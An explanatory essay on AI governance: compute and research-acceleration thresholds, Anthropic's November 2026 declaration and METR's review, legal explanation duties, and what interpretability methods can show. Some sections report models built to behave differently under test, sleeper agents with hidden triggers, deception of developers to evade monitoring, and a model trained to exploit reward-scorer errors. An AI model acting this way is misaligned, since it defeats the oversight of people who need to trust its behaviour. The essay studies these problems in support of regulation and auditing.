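New York's legislature tried to cover such cases in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which included distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. But at $2 an hour for an H100, the pass above would have cost a little over $1,000.

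None of these thresholds counts the compute used to *run* an AI model. A user can let the model work on a problem for longer, take the best of a hundred attempts, or have many copies work as a team, all without changing the total training compute. The uncounted compute may be greatest inside AI companies. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that these companies can run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as their customers can.

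When EU negotiators settled on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, few AI models besides GPT-4 exceeded it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 that did. The threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary products while missing some of the most capable small models.

### A threshold for faster research

Companies wrote their own thresholds before most of these laws existed, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring other dangerous abilities sooner than anyone had prepared for.

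Until early 2026 Anthropic asked the narrower question of whether an AI model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR then reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, because it thought the report's evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

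The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for AI models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" that AI is improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

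Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year of better methods and more compute is equivalent to multiplying compute by nine, a year at double speed is equivalent to multiplying it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would be a much smaller change. Anthropic clarified this in April after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either.

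### From "not yet" to "met"

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

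METR read both versions and published its findings on 5 November. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July AI models was low, but found it plausible, though not probable, that the company had already crossed its threshold by 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

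The public wording was therefore defensible, and the August report did contain a warning. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. But the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 doesn't affect anyone's safety and matters only because the rule sets a threshold at 2. Readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" could see which side of the threshold Anthropic had chosen, but not how close it was.

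Over the next few weeks the company changed its position in filings for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the first, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, giving her own view, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

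On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the document describing its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the earlier one covered only that model. Zinner looked for a separate public announcement of the decision and didn't find one.

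Letting expectations count is useful because a company that waits for test scores will act late. The scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast against data, as they can an observation, so they need to see how the forecaster made it. Anthropic did not name the AI models it had in mind, the acceleration it expected or the date. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

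Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, collected the data, made the forecast and announced the result. Under its policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decisions on its risk reports. The officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Unlike the German banks, though, Anthropic reported a result that brings it extra duties. It may have had a legal reason to be frank, since a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits. In the German study, the banks' interest rates were more revealing than their risk estimates because a bank loses money when it sets rates too low. A regulator could likewise compare an AI developer's safety reports with what it tells investors and insurers, since understating a risk to them can be expensive.

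### What follows from crossing

The extra duties are fairly mild. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and an internal team meant to find more jailbreaks than all the outside hackers in its bug-bounty programmes combined. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now recommends much stricter safeguards to the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace.

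One stronger promise remains. If Anthropic has or will soon have such an AI model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is clear.

Anthropic promises an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" AI model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. In November it declared the threshold met without naming any AI model that had crossed it, so it is unclear whether the promise now applies. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

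On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz predicts that if a leading lab's AI model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find a way round it. He also expects labs to take precautions with a model that stays under the threshold but is obviously dangerous. He thinks labs should honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because people in a hurry to release a product are good at finding reasons to dismiss one. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The contents page of its August report lists an updated threshold for AI research, although Anthropic had described the April rewording as a clarification that didn't significantly change the substance.

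Anthropic also wrote in August that a doubling was only a "potential early warning". It most fears a year in which progress has the effect of multiplying compute by between 10³ and 10¹⁰. If a normal year multiplies compute by nine, as in the policy's example, three normal years of progress in one would multiply it by 729, so the bottom of that range is only a little over three times the normal pace. METR's plausible range for October already reached a tripling, so a warning at a doubling may leave very little time.

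### Repairing a trigger

The simplest fix is a safety margin. METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the true figure were exactly 2, an estimate that noisy would be above about 1.5 in 95% of cases. A company that wants to catch a real doubling should therefore act at 1.5. The August figure of 1.97 would have met that threshold without any dispute over the third digit.

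The drawback of this rule is false alarms. If the true figure were 1.5, the rule would still trigger about half the time. That is tolerable when the duty is an extra review, but much less so when it is a halt to development. The duties should therefore grow in steps, with a review at 1.5 and a more burdensome duty at 2. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible.

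Adding indicators helps only if the rule combines them in the right way. Suppose there are three indicators with independent errors, and each misses 20% of dangerous AI models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If any one of them can trigger the duty, the rule misses under 1% of dangerous models but flags 27% of harmless ones. If all three must agree, it flags almost no harmless models but misses about half of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's test for acceleration requires every condition to be met, because the company must be satisfied about the doubling, its cause and its likely continuation. A first filter should instead let any one indicator trigger the duty.

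The EU already combines a compute threshold with expert designation. The European Commission can designate an AI model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users. Officials could have used this power on a model like R1. Designation is also hard to game, because there is no published number to stay under. But it takes skilled staff, invites lobbying and can end in court, so it works better as a backstop than as the main rule.

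Review dates give lawmakers a chance to update thresholds that have drifted out of date. Germany's brake expired after ten weeks, so parliament had to decide again whether it wanted the rule. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to update the state's definitions, which is slow for a field where time horizons grow tenfold in a year. A review can also loosen a rule just as it is about to apply. A regulator could guard against this by delaying any change by some months, so that a developer close to the threshold has to meet the old rule first.

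Of these repairs, outside measurement has the strongest support from the German bank study. A margin or an extra indicator helps little if the company can skew the numbers that go into it. METR controlled its own conclusions about Anthropic, but the company could decline individual requests for data, and METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased AI models itself. A regulator could add a version of the output floor by having outsiders calculate a crude estimate from public AI models and not allowing a developer's own figure to fall below it. This estimate would miss whatever a company keeps internal, as a bank's standard formula misses much about its borrowers, but it would limit how much a developer could gain from favourable assumptions.

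For the rest, someone needs the legal power to see the evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and related material. Officials bound to secrecy could read the forecasts without passing them on to Anthropic's competitors.

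## What the law asks AI developers to explain

Laws usually require an explanation from developers whose AI models cross a compute threshold and from companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. Most of these laws require documents, test results or the reasons for a decision. None sets a measurable standard of accuracy for claims about a model's internal workings, although the US rules on refusing credit come close.

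| Text | Who explains, and to whom | What they explain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Supplier to the organisation using the system | Purpose, accuracy, limits, how to read the output | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supplier to the people overseeing the system | Limits, and how to interpret and override the output | Same |
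| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Supplier to regulators and certifiers | General logic, design choices, data, tests | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but probably unusable until December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed, mainly to the EU's AI Office | Model documentation and risk reports | Voluntary, in use |
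| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the public and the state | Safety plans, test summaries, incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers to the public and the state | Much the same | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US credit rules | Lender to the applicant | Main reasons for a refusal | In force |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's most detailed explanation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as lifts.

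Under Article 13, suppliers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, sets out what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a supplier whose system lacks such features may have little to add.

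Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. A recruiter could do all of this without knowing what happens inside the neural network. Knowing that the system often underrates people who have changed careers would be more useful to her.

Annex IV requires the most explanation. The supplier's technical file must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimise. It must also include signed test reports. But a supplier could accurately describe a network's architecture, data and training goal without being able to say why the network rejected a particular applicant.

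Article 15 of the act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which suppliers must declare, but this applies to the system's outputs, not to explanations of them. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "correct", which would rule out a false description of how the system works, but an authority would struggle to prove that a description was wrong because the act gives no test for this.

For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, suppliers check their own files. If an outside certifier checks them, it can demand more tests or run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and it has exhausted "all other reasonable means".

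Articles 13 to 15 and Annex IV don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

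Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The amendment didn't change the article's start date, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply until December 2027, so a rejected job applicant probably can't use it yet.

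She may be able to use data protection law instead. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The explanation must therefore be true of the real system, but the court did not say how closely a simplified account has to match it.

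The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces many of these rules, can now also order companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. This power covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as the main chatbots. The office can fine a company for a misleading answer. The European Union has not specified what such an explanation must contain, so a lot depends on whether officials ask good questions.

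### General-purpose and frontier models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had to document their models under EU law since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

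Signatories fill in a form about each model's size, architecture, training data and energy use. For the most capable models, they also send the AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Few laws require anything like this list, which defines the justification's domain of validity.

The code also calls for rigorous tests that others could reproduce. An interpretability finding offered as part of a test would presumably have to meet the same general standard. The code doesn't specify an acceptable error rate for such findings, or what evidence would show that a finding describes a real cause of the model's behaviour.

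California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must say what kind of information they removed and why.

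One kind of incident that developers must report to California is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such a report comes close to a claim about the model's internals, but a developer could establish that the incident happened from the model's actions and logs, without showing which internal process produced the deception.

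SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that wrongly said its model had no hidden goals would probably not have broken the law if it honestly believed this on reasonable grounds.

Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

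### Reasons for refusing a loan

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

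The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must "accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is the closest any of these texts comes to setting a standard of accuracy for claims about how a model works. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

For scoring systems that award points, the commentary suggests methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. An applicant might have 20 points for payment history, where those people average 40, and 10 for length of credit history, where they average 15. The shortfall is larger for payment history, so it comes first on the list of reasons. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

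A neural network that combines hundreds of variables doesn't assign separate points to each one, so the lender needs another method to estimate how much each factor contributed. The regulation sets no limit on that method's error. The credit rules are therefore a partial exception. They require accurate reasons and provide a way to find them for points systems, but no way to check the reasons a lender extracts from a more complex model.

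### The limits of explanation methods

In September 2025, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published a paper on whether banks and insurers can meet supervisors' expectations when they use complex AI. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) presents its writers' own views, not BIS policy.

Three common methods for explaining a model's output are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, so an insurer might tell a driver that her driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on her premium. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a person's details and fits a simpler model to the results. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the inputs, such as a higher income, that would have produced a different decision.

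Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of such explanation methods. An explanation may not match what the model did. It may change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider group of customers. There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A misleading explanation can also look plausible.

Without an accepted measure, the other problems are hard to detect. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than £30,000 and owes more than £10,000. An applicant who meets both conditions could have got the loan by earning more or by owing less. "Your income was too low" and "your debts were too high" are both true, so the lender can choose which reason to give her.

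Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reflect how they reached the answer. A bank that buys a language model from another company may also never learn what data the developer trained it on.

The paper proposes that supervisors demand more explanation where a mistake would do more harm. It also proposes that firms combine several explanation methods and justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A model that falls somewhat short on explanation could still be acceptable if it performed clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, but the firm would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic cut-off. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict it to certain loans or apply a stricter output floor.

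These proposals are sensible, but the exemption covers only models with a limited "explainability gap", and the paper reports that there is no accepted way to measure explanations. The output floor avoids this problem because a supervisor can apply it without understanding the bank's model.

### Choosing what to summarise

A regulator who can't understand a whole model must choose which simplified explanation of it to request. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) analyse this choice mathematically and test their answer on American credit records.

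In their set-up, a lender builds a complex model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as more caution about borrowers who would default in a recession. She can't follow the model, but she can see a linear regression that summarizes how its scores relate to a few variables, and she can require the coefficients to take particular values. The lender must meet that requirement but can still choose everything the summary leaves out to suit itself.

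For example, suppose half of all applicants have defaulted before, and one in five has a home-equity credit line, which lets people borrow against their house. Applicants who have defaulted are as likely as others to have a credit line. The lender expects people with a credit line to repay more often in normal times, so it adds 10 points to their scores. The regulator worries about a recession, in which those people would repay less often, and wants to subtract 10 points instead. Both agree that a past default should lower a score by 20 points.

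If the summary can include only one variable, past default is the best general choice because it explains 86% of the variation in the lender's scores. But the parties already agree about past default, and the summary would leave out credit lines, which they disagree about.

The table shows scores for people who have never defaulted. Everyone else scores 20 points lower. The last column is the average squared difference from the scores the regulator wants.

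| Rule | No credit line | Credit line | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 85 | 95 | 80 |
| Summary by past default | 81 | 91 | 64 |
| Simple model using only past default | 83 | 83 | 16 |
| Summary by credit line | 85 | 75 | 0 |

When the regulator controls the summary based on past default, she can only make the lender lower everyone's score by 4 points, so people with credit lines still score 10 points more than people without them. She would do better to ban the complex model and allow only a model that uses past default. A summary based on credit line works best, even though credit line explains only 14% of the variation in the lender's scores.

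The same logic holds in general, where the lender prefers a score L and the regulator prefers a score P. With a summary, the regulator's loss is the part of L − P that the summary variables can't reproduce. With a ban on complex models, the loss is the part of P that a simple model can't reproduce. A summary is therefore better for the regulator than a ban when the disagreement, L − P, is easier to describe than P itself, and the best summary is the one that best describes the disagreement.

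Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a complex model on 518 variables and limited each summary to five. In one test, the regulator wanted a smaller gap in scores between white and ethnic-minority applicants. The table shows the resulting gap in approval rates when the lender accepts anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The last column shows the share of the variation in repayment that each model explains, converted from the researchers' error figures.

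| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.55 | 28% |
| Complex, best general summary | 0.87 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 21% |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 15% |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 12% |

The targeted summary almost eliminated the approval gap, and the model still predicted repayment much better than either simple model. But most of the improvement came from having any summary at all. The regulator's simple model had a slightly smaller gap in average scores (3.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the model with the targeted summary), though its predictions were much worse.

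In the other test, the regulator cared about a recession, and targeting hardly helped. Her prediction error was 0.178 with no rule, 0.156 with either summary and 0.175 with her preferred simple model. The general and targeted summaries used similar variables because mostly the same factors predicted defaults in ordinary times and in the recession. The recession was also artificial, since the researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected would all default in bad times and all repay in good ones.

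The case against banning complex models is therefore stronger than the case for targeting, at least in these data. Targeting should matter most when the disagreement is about something that has little effect on the model's overall behaviour. For an AI model, that could be a single dangerous skill, such as hacking, that barely affects its general test scores.

### Tailoring the model to the summary

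A lender who knows which summary the regulator will use can design its model to look good on that summary. The theory accounts for part of this by letting the lender choose everything outside the summary. But it assumes that the lender wants accurate predictions, and that the regulator knows the data and where the two disagree.

In the credit-line example, a lender that profits from risky loans could instead score half of the people with credit lines 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low. Their average score would be exactly what the regulator demanded, and the lender could keep lending to the half it preferred. The regulator would need a more detailed summary to notice.

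Firms can also manipulate the explanation itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani on a bail model that relied on race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote misleading explanations that instead named features correlated with race and gender. These explanations matched the model's outputs well and made people more willing to trust it.

Dylan Slack and colleagues attacked the methods more directly in 2020. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on altered data, which often don't resemble any real person. The team built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone for real defendants, but switched to an irrelevant feature when the data looked artificial. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly reduced their emissions when they detected a test. LIME usually reported the irrelevant feature as the most important one. The trick also worked on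 SHAP, but less reliably.

The summary that Blattner and colleagues propose is less vulnerable to this trick because the regulator can calculate it from real applicants' scores. She should take those scores from the lender's records of actual decisions, since a lender could otherwise submit one model for inspection and use another. She can also check other variables without warning, which would make it riskier for a lender to prepare only for the announced ones.

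Blattner and colleagues also consider penalising lenders for bad results, such as too many defaults. That would catch some tricks that no summary of the model reveals, but the evidence comes only after the loans have gone bad, and it doesn't easily show whether the lender was reckless or unlucky. They therefore expect the best regulation to combine such penalties with checks on the model before the lender uses it.

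## What interpretability research can show about an AI model

LIME, SHAP and the regression summaries that Blattner and colleagues tested all work from a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the calculations in between. They make *mechanistic claims*, which are claims that a particular part or process inside a model causes a particular behaviour.

Interpretability researchers study a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For every token, each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list, often thousands of numbers long. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same. Someone with full access to the model can record all the activations and alter them mid-calculation to see what happens to the output.

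### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to detect deceptive answers. She labels a set of answers as deceptive or honest, runs them through the AI model and records the activations at one layer. The simplest probe takes the average for each group and subtracts one from the other. With two numbers per answer instead of thousands, the averages might be

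deceptive: (4, 1)

honest: (1, 2)

difference: (3, −1)

Researchers call the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest answers a *direction*. In this example, the direction is (3, −1). To score a new answer, a researcher multiplies its activations by the matching numbers in the direction and adds the results. The average deceptive answer, with activations (4, 1), scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11 and the average honest one scores 1, so she might set the threshold halfway, at 6. An answer with activations (3, 2) scores 7, so the probe flags it.

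Probes take little enough computing power to run on every answer, and some work surprisingly well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a test on "sleeper agents", AI models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. The probe's makers built it from examples as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no, without showing it the trigger or the misbehaviour. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. However, the two kinds of input produced very different activations, and deception might be harder to detect in an AI model that became deceptive by accident.

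A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the property. If most of the deceptive examples are about money, the probe may be detecting the topic of money rather than deception. A complicated probe may memorise its examples. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it gets 90% right with the real labels and 85% with the random ones, most of its success probably comes from its own flexibility.

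Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the AI model *uses* the information, which may be left over from an earlier step. The information may also be present when a probe fails to find it, stored in a form that the probe can't read.

### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, a researcher has to know what she is looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers in a layer, so each number takes part in many unrelated concepts and means little on its own. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero, then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its training program minimises

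reconstruction error + λ × total size of the entries

where a larger λ pushes more of the entries to zero. Each entry is a *feature*. A layer with 4,000 numbers might have 32,000 features, with about 50 active for any one token. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "chemicals used in explosives".

The label may fit those passages but not passages that activate the feature more weakly. Training a second SAE from a different random start can also produce different features. In a failure called *absorption*, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a "weapons" feature might stay at zero for a text about rifles because the SAE has a separate "rifles" feature. An inspector who monitored only "weapons" would miss the text.

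SAEs have also disappointed in practical tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used them to build probes in conditions where a list of meaningful features ought to help, such as when examples are scarce, labels are wrong or data is unfamiliar. The SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. This is good evidence against using an SAE when an inspector already knows what she wants to detect, but weaker evidence about open-ended exploration, which is what SAEs were designed for.

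### Circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that carries out one behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by interfering with components and watching the output. In *ablation*, they replace a component's activations with a neutral value, such as their average. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) sets out activation patching formally.

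For example, a researcher might want to know which components recall where the Eiffel Tower is. She writes one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and an otherwise identical one about the Colosseum, and measures how strongly the AI model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" as the next word. Suppose the preference is +4 for the first prompt and −2 for the second. She then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but gives one component the activations it had in the Eiffel Tower run. If the preference rises to +2.5, that component has recovered

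(2.5 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 75%

of the difference. She repeats this for the other components and keeps the ones that matter.

Lan and colleagues warn that patching can make different components look important if the researcher uses a different second prompt or measures probabilities instead of raw scores. Patching can also create combinations of activations that the network would never produce by itself, so its behaviour during the experiment may be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use.

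Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can test whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Suppose the AI model answers 90% of questions about landmarks correctly. If it gets 27% right without the circuit, the necessity score is 1 − 27 ÷ 90 = 0.7. If it gets 72% right with everything except the circuit disabled, the sufficiency score is 72 ÷ 90 = 0.8. Researchers need both scores because networks often contain redundant components. If a network has two copies of the same mechanism, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a necessity score of zero even though together they produce all of the behavior.

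### Steering

Researchers can also *steer* an AI model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it generates text. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then drops that advice when he insists it was only stress. To make the chatbot more likely to keep to its advice, the developer records its activations for texts where someone stands by an assessment and texts where someone abandons one. The developer then subtracts the second average from the first and adds the result to the chatbot's activations at every step.

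Removing a direction takes one subtraction. In the probe example, the flagged answer had activations (3, 2) and a score of 7, and the squared length of the direction is 3² + 1² = 10:

(3, 2) − (7 ÷ 10) × (3, −1) = (0.9, 2.7)

The new score is 3 × 0.9 − 2.7 = 0, so this probe can no longer detect the information. If the AI model now behaves differently, it was probably using that information. If its behavior doesn't change, it may also have stored the same information elsewhere.

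Steering that works on one set of prompts often weakens on related ones without producing an error message. Simpler methods may also work better. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which written instructions and extra training often controlled AI models more effectively than interpretability methods did. Steering may therefore be more useful to a regulator for testing what causes a model's behavior than as a safeguard.

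### How much a finding supports

A developer that says it has "found the deception feature" could be making any of several claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active when the AI model deceives | A probe that works on new examples | The AI model may not use the feature |
| Changing the feature changes how often the AI model deceives | Steering or patching, compared with random changes of the same size | Other processes may matter more |
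| The feature accounts for most of the deception | High necessity and sufficiency on many kinds of input | Untested inputs may take another route |
| Nothing else in the AI model produces deception | A search of the whole network on every kind of input it might meet | Nobody can search a large AI model this thoroughly |

The bottom row describes an *absence claim*, a claim that an AI model lacks some property. Researchers can support the other three claims by experimenting on a feature they have already found. An absence claim also covers everything they haven't examined, and a single counterexample refutes it.

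Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model contains a deception circuit, which could equally well be anywhere in the network. Researchers examine 30% of the network's computations, in a search that would certainly detect a circuit there, and find nothing. The chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

Nobody can say with much confidence what share of a large AI model's computations a study has covered. Barez and colleagues therefore want developers to report which parts they searched and with which tools, rather than claim that the model has no deception circuit.

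Researchers also run many circuit searches on a stand-in, a more readable network trained to imitate the original AI model. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so the original could have a deception circuit even if the stand-in has none.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that an AI model that hides a property during behavioural tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. They conclude that showing a model lacks a property requires evidence from inside the model, but accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide that evidence alone.

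### Thousands of explanations for one behaviour

An exhaustive search may still not settle how a network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on a logic problem called XOR, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There is more than one way to calculate it:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

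The two methods always give the same answer but take different steps. For example, only the upper one computes whether both inputs are 1.

One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check circuit by circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000. The team also started with two candidate methods of calculation and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both methods passed the standard causal test perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

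The ambiguity was worse in slightly larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, although the effect faded after four tasks.

These are toy networks. A large language model has to do many things with the same components, so it might allow fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think that anyone who relies on this argument should have to show that it holds. Published research includes at least one cautionary case, in which two teams gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a type of algebra. Both accounts passed peer review, and a third team later found that each was incomplete.

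How much it matters if several explanations pass the same tests depends on what the explanation is for. A regulator who wants to predict or block a behaviour can use any explanation that lets her do so reliably. A court that has to decide which internal process caused an accident has a harder task, because opposing experts could each present a different circuit that passes every test.

### A planted objective

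Researchers can measure how well a search works by planting something for it to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in an "auditing game". They taught an AI model about errors in the programs that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from these programs, even when they scored answers wrongly.

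Four teams then investigated the AI model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team failed to find it, having only been able to send the model messages and read the replies.

Seth and Sankarapu present the game as a success for interpretability. The winners used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried behavioural tricks, so the game is better evidence for deep access than for any one method. The sample is also small, and an approach that found such objectives only 37% of the time would still succeed three times out of three in about one game in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

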